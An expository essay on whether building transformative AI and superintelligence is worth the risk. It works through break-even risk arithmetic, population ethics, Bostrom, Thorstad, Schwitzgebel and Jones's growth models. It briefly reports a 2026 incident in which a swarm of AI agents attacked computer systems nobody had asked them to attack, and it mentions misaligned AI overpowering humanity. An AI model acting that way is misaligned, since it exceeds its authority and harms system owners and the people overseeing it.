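# Is building transformative AI worth the risk, and what would be lost by never building it?

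## The question, the alternatives and the basic arithmetic

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it. Many of the people involved expect great benefits, such as an end to most disease, but many of them also think it could go so badly that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have tried to work out whether the benefits are worth that risk, and how much humanity would lose by never taking it. Their answers differ widely, largely because they value different things.

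The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined it by its effects and left open how far it would resemble a human mind. Software that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it were poor at everything else. Superintelligence is a narrower term for AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. The difference matters because most of the arguments about risk concern superintelligence, and people could decide against building it and still have AI that transformed the economy.

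Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they argue that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people, so research should speed up sharply once AI labour is about as large as human labour. They expect longer healthy lives and great material abundance to follow. They also expect a smaller speed-up where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development, which weakens the hope of a quick end to disease.

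People fear several kinds of disaster from transformative AI. AI systems might be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and capable enough to overpower humanity. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power, and that faster science would also produce new weapons. Amodei points to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic harm.

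### Compared with what

The claim that building superintelligence has "negative expected value" has a definite meaning only once the alternative is specified. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette. A person who declines to play roulette walks away healthy. He argues that humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because refusing it is also risky.

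The baseline is how the world would go without superintelligence. Bostrom's account of it includes 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, widespread suffering among people and animals, and some continuing risk of extinction from other technologies. But medicine would also go on improving and people would still have weaker AI, and leaving out these benefits makes the baseline look worse than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025), which announced a public statement against superintelligence, emphasizes what AI tools could still do for human flourishing.

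Forgoing means never building superintelligence. Delay means building it later than one could, usually so that safety researchers have time to lower the risk. Once both are on the table there are three comparisons to make, and an argument that settles one may leave the others open:

- Build now or never: today's risk, against the baseline for good.
- Build now or later: today's risk, against a lower risk reached after years in which people go on dying of ordinary causes.
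- Build later or never: the risk that remains once safety researchers have done what they can, against the baseline for good.

Much of the public argument is about delay. Amodei wants companies to slow down but says he does not mean a halt, although he feels the harm that waiting can do (his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later). The signatories of the Future of Life Institute statement want a prohibition at least until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. That is a delay of unknown length, and it would mean giving up superintelligence only if those conditions were never met. The objection that humanity must not give up superintelligence for ever therefore does not, by itself, answer the signatories.

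### Expected value and the break-even risk

The expected value of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 60%. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it at home yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so one should take it. If the three outcomes were instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would yield 4 and leaving it 4.4, so one should leave it. Similarly, people who agree that a successful superintelligence would be best, forgoing it second best and catastrophe worst may still disagree about whether to build it, because the decision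 also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

For superintelligence, let *p* be the catastrophe probability: the chance that building it kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Many people call this p(doom), though they do not all count the same outcomes. Let *G* be the value of success, *B* the value of catastrophe and *N* the value of forgoing. Building then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* + *pB*, and it beats forgoing when

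(1 − *p*)*G* + *pB* > *N*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *G* − *N* > *p*(*G* − *B*). Since success is better than catastrophe, *G* − *B* is positive, and one can divide by it:

*p* < (*G* − *N*) / (*G* − *B*).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and forgoing are equally good. The numerator is how much better success is than forgoing, and the denominator is how much better success is than catastrophe. The break-even risk therefore depends only on where the value of forgoing lies between the values of catastrophe and success. It is 80% if forgoing lies a fifth of the way up from catastrophe to success, and 10% if it lies nine tenths of the way up.

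Some invented numbers show how easily the verdict turns. Suppose that the catastrophe probability is 50% in every case.

| Case | *G* | *B* | *N* | Break-even risk | Expected value of building | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 50 | Build |
| Only *N* changes | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 50 | Forgo |
| Only *B* changes | 100 | −100 | 20 | 40% | 0 | Forgo |

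People can change their values for *N* or *B* without changing their opinion of how dangerous AI is. Someone who learns that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing within a few decades might raise *N* from 20 to 60. They might also lower *B* from 0 to −100 if they decide that a catastrophe would leave lasting misery rather than an empty world.

The sign of an expected value, however, has no meaning by itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, adding the same constant to every utility never changes which act has the highest expected value. If we subtract 90 from each value in the first row, success is worth 10, catastrophe −90 and forgoing −70. Building now then has an expected value of −40, but it is still the better choice by the same 30 points.

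Delay can be better than both building now and never building. With the same starting values but a risk today of 90%, building now is worth 10 and never building is worth 20. If some years of safety research would bring the risk down to 30%, and the deaths and hardship of those years subtract 5 points, building later is worth 70 − 5 = 65. If the risk today is 50%, building now is worth 50, which is more than never building but still less than waiting. This assumes that the research works and that humanity does build after the wait, and people dispute both assumptions.

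The formula allows only two outcomes for building, but real futures are more varied. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the outcome doesn't depend on alignment alone, contrary to the common view that humanity will either lose everything or go on to solve its other problems with AI's help. If a dictator controlled obedient superintelligent machines, alignment would have succeeded and the result would still be terrible. The arithmetic still works if *G* and *B* are averages over many futures, but then *G* has to include the bad futures in which nobody lost control of the AI. Anyone who treats *G* as paradise will calculate a break-even risk that is too high.

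### The choices of value behind G, B and N

The three numbers cannot be measured. They depend first on whose welfare counts. Most people would include everyone now alive, and many would add animals. If AI systems can have good lives that matter in their own right, a world where they had replaced humanity might not be close to the worst outcome, and *B* would rise. Adding up welfare across individuals is also difficult, because if utility records only what each person prefers, it doesn't determine how one person's gain compares with another's loss.

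The greatest disagreement is over people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. On an impersonal view, additional good lives make the world better, whoever lives them. Derek Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a woman plans to conceive in a few months and learns that her child will have a disability unless she has treatment now. If she refuses, that same child will be worse off than he would have been, so a person-affecting view can explain why refusing is wrong. In the second, a woman has a temporary illness that would disable any child she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will conceive a different, healthy child. If she doesn't wait, the child she has is no worse off, provided his life is worth living, because otherwise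 he would never have existed. A person-affecting view therefore gives no objection on the child's behalf, while on an impersonal view she should wait because the healthy child's life would go better.

Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive under one policy are not the people who would have lived under another. A policy that ruins the far future therefore harms nobody in particular, and a person-affecting principle gives that ruin no weight. Parfit thought this counted heavily against person-affecting views.

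Both women were going to have a child, whereas extinction also affects how many people there will ever be. The textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines the total view, the best-known impersonal view, as the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. More happy people means more well-being. Jan Narveson took the opposite side in 1967, arguing that utilitarians were committed to making people happy but not to creating happy people. Thornley writes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that nobody is ever required to create extra people, other things being equal. For someone who holds a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people it kills. On the total view, those deaths are a small part of the loss, because every good life that would have followed is lost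 too.

*G* also depends heavily on how we value extra years of life, since longer life is one of the main things superintelligence might provide. Bostrom describes a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails brings immediate death, and he observes that few people would accept it, even with a $10,000 bonus. For someone with 40 years left, heads means 80 years and tails means none. If every year counted equally, the break-even risk would be (80 − 40) / 80, or 50%, and any bonus should make the flip worth taking. People who refuse apparently value the second 40 years less than the first. If the second 40 are worth half as much, success is worth the equivalent of only 60 years, and the break-even risk falls to a third.

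Suffering may also weigh more than happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that Narveson's slogan sounds much less plausible when it is applied to misery, so that we are against making people miserable but not against making miserable people. Even Narveson agreed that we should not create miserable beings, though he denied that we have a matching reason to create happy ones. Someone who takes this asymmetry seriously will focus most on how much misery each future contains. Human extinction might then not be the worst outcome, because an advanced civilisation could create suffering on a far larger scale.

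Finally, some people care about things other than welfare. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) declares that the company would rather have no superintelligence than one that took the future out of human hands. It makes no exception for an AI that would govern kindly and leave everyone healthy and rich. One can include control in the formula by lowering the value of any future without it. If one instead treats control as a condition that no amount of welfare can outweigh, the break-even risk no longer settles the matter. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, names goods that cannot be compared as one of four main challenges to expected utility theory. The other three, infinite values, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, could plausibly arise here too.

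### Humanity's choice and a single company's choice

The question throughout is what humanity should do, as if it could decide together, although no such decision-maker exists. Bostrom says nobody has full control over the timing, so he does not draw policy recommendations directly from his calculations.

The calculation is different for a single company or country, because a rival may build superintelligence if it stops, so its *N* is not a world without superintelligence. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, on colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people take over if their companies stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they go on. In the second row of the table, forgoing is worth 60 and building at a 50% risk is worth 50, so humanity should forgo.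 But suppose a rival is certain to build at that 50% risk, and a more careful company could get there first with a risk of 45%. For the careful company, stopping leads to a world worth 50 and building to one worth 55, so it should build. That reasoning holds only if the rival really would go ahead, and if the careful company does not make everyone less careful by joining the race.

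## Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay and permanent loss

In 2003 Nick Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper on what humanity loses by developing advanced technology slowly. He reasoned mainly from the total view and assumed that future lives would be worth living, which some writers on suffering doubt. The paper is about technology in general, but *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* traces longtermists' opposition to faster AI back to it. Longtermists think that effects on the far future matter most in our biggest decisions.

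### What a delay costs

Stars give off enormous amounts of energy that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, humanity loses 10²³ possible lives for every century it delays settling the supercluster. Bostrom rounds this to a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) lives per second.

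That estimate is cautious because it counts only biological people. Bostrom also considers minds that run on computers. The energy of one star might power 10⁴² operations per second, and he estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second of delay. This assumes that a simulated brain has experiences like ours.

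Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though his figures seem to favor hurrying. On the biological estimate, a ten-year delay would mean 10²² fewer lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so the delay would lose only one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. To see where this comes from, suppose the settled future would last *T* years and produce value *v* in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *P* of getting there. The expected value is *PvT*. Now suppose that waiting *d* years raises *P* by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (*P* + 0.01)*v*(*T* − *d*), and waiting is worthwhile if

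(*P* + 0.01)*v*(*T* − *d*) > *PvT*, or *d* < 0.01*T* / (*P* + 0.01).

If waiting raises the probability from 99% to 100%, the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01*T*, which is 10 million years when *T* is a billion. If it raises the probability from 50% to 51%, the limit is almost 20 million years. The value per year, *v*, cancels out, so the conclusion depends on how long the future is compared with the delay, not on how many people could live around a star. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point.

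The derivation assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If pandemics, wars and other dangers carried a combined extinction risk of 0.1% per century, ten centuries of waiting would use up the whole percentage point. These dangers therefore limit how long it is sensible to wait far more than the loss of unused starlight does.

The conclusion also changes on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, which Bostrom discussed in the same paper. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. Preventing it would be very important, but it would compete with ending poverty and disease. However, Bostrom thought there was a real chance that technology would halt ageing within decades, so some people now alive could have enormously long lives. For that to happen, humanity has to survive and the technology has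 to arrive before they die. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Bostrom quantified that trade-off in 2026.

### Never as an existential catastrophe

If delay costs so little, it is tempting to think that giving up superintelligence altogether would cost little too. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) shows why that doesn't follow. An existential risk, on his definition, threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He distinguishes four classes by their relation to technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly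 achieve:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity but irreversibly wastes most of its potential. Machines without consciousness might replace people, for example, and leave a rich world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

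"Humanity" here includes whatever descends from us, so replacement by AI doesn't automatically count as extinction. Whether AI successors would realise the future's value is a separate dispute.

Permanent stagnation is the class relevant to forgoing superintelligence. It includes cases where civilisation collapses and never recovers, where it collapses repeatedly, and where progress levels off above where it is today. Bostrom's example of levelling off is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, and a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might amount to that.

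Bostrom considers such an outcome about as serious as extinction because almost all the lives that were possible would never exist. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁶ lives, whereas the 10²³ people of a settled supercluster would make 10³⁰ over the same period. Humanity could therefore live happily on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable and still realise only one hundred-trillionth of the possible lives. On the total view, this is a far greater loss than a delay of a million years, which would forfeit a thousandth of the future.

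### Whether maturity requires superintelligence

Humanity might still settle the stars without superintelligence. Let *q* be the probability that it would reach a full and good future by other means. If we set the value of catastrophe at 0 and the value of success at 1, never building superintelligence is worth *q*, and the break-even risk of catastrophe from building it is 1 − *q*. Humanity should therefore accept a risk of at most 10% if *q* is 90%, and at most 90% if *q* is 10%. If superintelligence were the only way to reach such a future, *q* would be 0, and an argument famous for putting safety first would imply that humanity should take any risk short of certain catastrophe, provided that the only alternative was never to build. In practice humanity could also build later at a lower risk, which on this view is far better than building now or never building.

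Even if progress were much slower without superintelligence, the delay would matter little. If human scientists with weaker AI took 100,000 years to do what superintelligence could do in a century, the difference would be about one ten-thousandth of a billion-year future. Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilisation could do include settling space with self-replicating probes and enhancing human biology. Neither obviously requires superintelligence if people have that long to work on it, although nobody knows.

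A mature civilisation could also build superintelligent minds, and Bostrom expects it to be superintelligent itself or to have superintelligent advisers. So a humanity that could never build superintelligence would not be mature in his sense. But he adds in a note that a mature civilisation only needs to be able to develop its possible technologies easily and quickly if it decides to, and doesn't have to use them all. People who could build superintelligence but kept choosing not to would not be stagnating merely because of that choice. They might still waste most of their potential, which would be a flawed realization, but they could change their minds. Losing the ability to build it would be worse because it would remove that option.

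Permanent stagnation may be difficult to bring about. Bostrom thinks humanity is less likely to stay on a plateau the longer the period considered, because sooner or later it will either advance towards technological maturity or collapse. He compares humanity to a rocket, which uses less fuel hovering than climbing but crashes when the fuel runs out. A ban meant to be permanent might therefore turn out to be a long delay, and little would be lost if humanity survived it. But he also warns that a system strong enough to watch everyone and suppress dangerous technology could itself cause permanent stagnation under a repressive regime.

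Even milder controls could do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, imagines a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but would make every later age 5% worse, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. Humanity could expect 95% of the future's value with this government and 99% without it. Bostrom suggests that people concerned with humanity as a whole should usually consider only the probability of existential catastrophe, but that rule would favour the government, which is the worse option. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if enforcing it did lasting damage to politics.

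### If the danger never passes

The 10-million-year figure depends on humanity lasting a billion years if it survives the dangerous transition. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would. His paper *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future, summed over all centuries, is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if it is 20%. A risk of 20% is close to what people who worry about extinction believe about the present century. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

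Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*. They then have a probability of *fr* of preventing extinction this century. Preventing it would save this century and everything after it, which is worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The expected value of the reduction is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. So halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth one century.

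We can redo Bostrom's calculation in the same way. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*. If *r* is 20%, that is 0.05*v*, so the reduction would justify giving up about five years of civilisation's value, instead of ten million years.

If people spread through space in all directions, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of each century might grow with it. But if the risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth only about 60 times as much as the present century, because humanity probably wouldn't last long enough to spread very far.

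Thorstad thinks that anyone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must also believe in a "time of perils", an idea often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the danger is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% under different versions of that belief.

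| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For safety to deserve priority, the danger has to be brief as well as temporary. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

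Bostrom gives several reasons why the risk should fall after maturity. No single planetary disaster could destroy many self-sustaining space colonies, fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers would see threats coming. Thorstad agrees that colonies would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. However, Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, and a hostile AI or an engineered pandemic could probably follow people to Mars. Thorstad discusses the possibility that AI itself would end the danger only in a footnote, where he says the subject is too large for one paper. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader objects that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another replies that the idea of a godlike AI that fixes everything is "severely unproven".

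That footnote matters a great deal for the choice between building superintelligence and forgoing it. Suppose that only superintelligence can end the danger. A world that forgoes it and keeps facing a 20% risk every century is worth four centuries, while a world that builds it successfully and cuts the risk to 0.01% is worth 9,999. The break-even risk is then 1 − 4/9,999, or 99.96%. If people could reduce the risk to 0.1% without superintelligence, the break-even risk would be 90%, and if they could reduce it to 0.01%, nothing would be lost by forgoing superintelligence. Thorstad's model lowers the estimated value of safety work, but it doesn't show that little would be lost by never building superintelligence. It also implies a large loss from waiting, since each century of delay at a 20% risk removes a fifth of the expected future.

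*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that a modest probability of reaching near-total safety is enough to answer Thorstad. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million per century after two centuries. In the safe case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 16,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, so the 1% chance of that case contributes about 160.

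*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about smaller disagreements. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure implies an expected future of about 1,000 years, and a figure ten times lower implies about 10,000. Because the more hopeful estimate dominates the average, someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of 0.018% a year.

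Thorstad can reply that long-term survival demands more than people realise. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists should look at the risk in each period rather than the cumulative risk over the whole future. To have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about 1.4 in a million per century. That standard is extremely demanding, but it would take great confidence to put the chance of meeting it below one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the example above yields 16 centuries. The argument for safety still holds, but it is weaker and depends on a guess about how safe the world can ever become.

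### Effects a billion years away

Another objection is that nobody can foresee how their actions will affect the distant future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we should give no weight to what we expect our actions to achieve a billion years from now. A donation made today can help people who live that far away only if a long chain of events holds. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even if it has only a 1% chance of breaking every million years, its chance of lasting is about 0.004%.

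We may not know whether an action would help or harm the far future. To show how easily people can invent arguments about it, Schwitzgebel makes a mock case for nuclear war. He supposes that a war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks we have no good way of telling which of such arguments to believe, and that we should plan for something like the next thousand years rather than the far future.

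Schwitzgebel presented these arguments at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, then a centre of longtermist research, and describes the response in *The Meta-Epistemic Objection to Longtermism* (2024). Several people there thought that one should discount heavily for ignorance and overconfidence, but could then reasonably choose an action that still looked better for the far future. He replies that such weak evidence would mostly add error. He compares it to a horoscope with a trace of predictive value, which people would struggle not to trust too much.

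A better answer is that some effects don't fade. Schwitzgebel concedes that destroying the Earth today could reasonably be expected to make the far future much worse. Building a superintelligence with a high probability of catastrophe is closer to destroying the Earth than to making a donation. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends the point to other lasting changes, since advanced AI might allow today's institutions, values or distribution of power to become permanent.

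This answer works better against risking extinction than against forgoing superintelligence. Extinction is permanent, whereas a ban would last only if every later generation kept it up. Unless something makes the ban irreversible, we have little reason to think that a decision to forgo superintelligence now would still bind anyone in 10,000 years, so we shouldn't count a billion years of loss against it.

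### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Maximising expected value can lead to strange choices when the possible gains are large enough. Bostrom estimates that the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if most minds ran on computers. A one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing that future would be worth 10¹² lives in expectation, so someone maximising expected value should prefer that chance to saving everyone alive today for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bostrom acknowledges that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems and sets them aside.

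Someone who ignored all tiny probabilities could still prefer safety to speed in building superintelligence. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. Even counting only the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could support, and no computer minds in other galaxies, cutting that risk by one percentage point would save an expected 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population. The claim that never building superintelligence would be a huge loss is easier to challenge, because almost all of that loss is what humanity would gain beyond a long and happy life on Earth.

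Some people would avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live in freedom, peace and great happiness, on Earth or beyond it if they choose. Most of us would prefer a guarantee of this world to a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better still. If such a world had 90% of the value of the best possible future, and people could create it with weaker AI, the break-even risk for superintelligence would be only 10%. On the total view, the break-even risk would be almost 100% if people with only weaker AI stayed on Earth forever.

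The limit has its own problems. If value levels off as the total grows, then how much good we can do today depends on how many happy beings have already lived elsewhere, perhaps in alien civilisations we know nothing about. If there have been a great many, anything we add is so small by comparison that the limit barely affects our choices. It also seems wrong to limit how bad suffering can be, but without such a limit, even a very small chance of a hellish future could outweigh utopia. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson raises the broader worry that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone must keep rejecting it even if future people were far more numerous, or much easier to help, than they are.

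## Jones's economic model of growth against extinction risk

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, and many also assume that there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used these assumptions to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He released the work as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and then published it in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Its two models measure the benefits of AI in consumption (the goods and services people use) and years of life. Jones made up some of the inputs for illustration, so the results are more useful for learning which assumptions matter than for deciding what to do.

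### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g*, but has a probability of about *δ* of killing everyone in each year it runs. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI before switching it off for good. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*), and the survivors' consumption is e^(*gT*) times what it was before.

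Let *u*(*c*) be the utility of living for a year at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the AI for another year costs *δu*(*c*), the chance of extinction times what people would lose. It also raises consumption by *gc*, which is worth *gc* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar. Society should keep the AI on until the cost has risen to equal the benefit:

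*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the rate at which people discount the future cancel out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

Jones bases the starting value on the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for preventing one death. That figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, such as $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

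If AI brings 10% growth at an annual risk of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How rich people must be by then depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Consumption, *c*, is scaled to equal 1 today. With a gamma of 1, the utility of a year of life is 6 + log *c*, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. With a gamma of 2, it is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth.

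| Gamma | Annual extinction risk | Years of running AI | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Today's | 0% |

With a gamma of 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log *c* years of consumption. This reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer (log *c* = 4). By comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%.

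At an annual risk of 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't run the AI at all. The same is true for any annual risk above 1.67%, whatever gamma is. Oddly, if AI became safer, with an annual risk of 0.5%, someone with a gamma of 1 would run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%, because each year's benefit would be so large relative to its risk.

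People with different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept an annual risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most 0.8%. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does (*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research).

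Jones's model makes AI look too attractive by assuming that the economy grows only while the AI is running. Tom Houlden relaxed this assumption in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post about Jones's paper for effective altruists. When Houlden let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, at an annual extinction risk of 1% and a gamma just above 1.

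### One gamble for permanent growth

Jones's second model more closely matches the choice between building superintelligence and never building it. In this model, AI either kills everyone as soon as people adopt it or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. Jones also considers a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones discounts the future by a further 1% a year, after allowing for births, for a total discount rate of 2%.

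With a gamma of 2, a future in which everyone always had the maximum utility of 7 would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of that maximum by 1/*c*. At 2% growth the shortfall shrinks by 2% a year, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and the future without AI is worth 325. A singularity that brought infinite wealth would remove the whole shortfall and be worth 350. Since extinction is worth zero, the break-even risk is (350 − 325)/350, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% would leave a shortfall of 8.3, which gives a break-even risk of 4.9%. Going from 10% growth to infinite wealth therefore adds only about two percentage points to the risk worth taking.

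| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If gamma is 1 or below, infinite consumption would have infinite utility, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. But the evidence for those values comes from people's choices at ordinary incomes, so it is weak evidence about how good life might be for someone a thousand times richer, who could buy things nobody has invented yet.

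Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that the upper limit on utility may rise as technology improves. Someone with unlimited wealth today can probably live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are better medicines, foods and machines to buy. If AI doubled the limit from 7 to 14, and it stayed at 7 without AI, infinite consumption would be worth 700 and the break-even risk would be 54% instead of 7.1%. Jones's low figures depend on a fixed limit as well as a high gamma.

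### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also halves mortality, life expectancy increases to 200 years, and the break-even risk at 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. Even if AI did not raise growth, halving mortality would justify a risk of about 26%. People gain less from extra wealth as they get richer, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first, apart from discounting.

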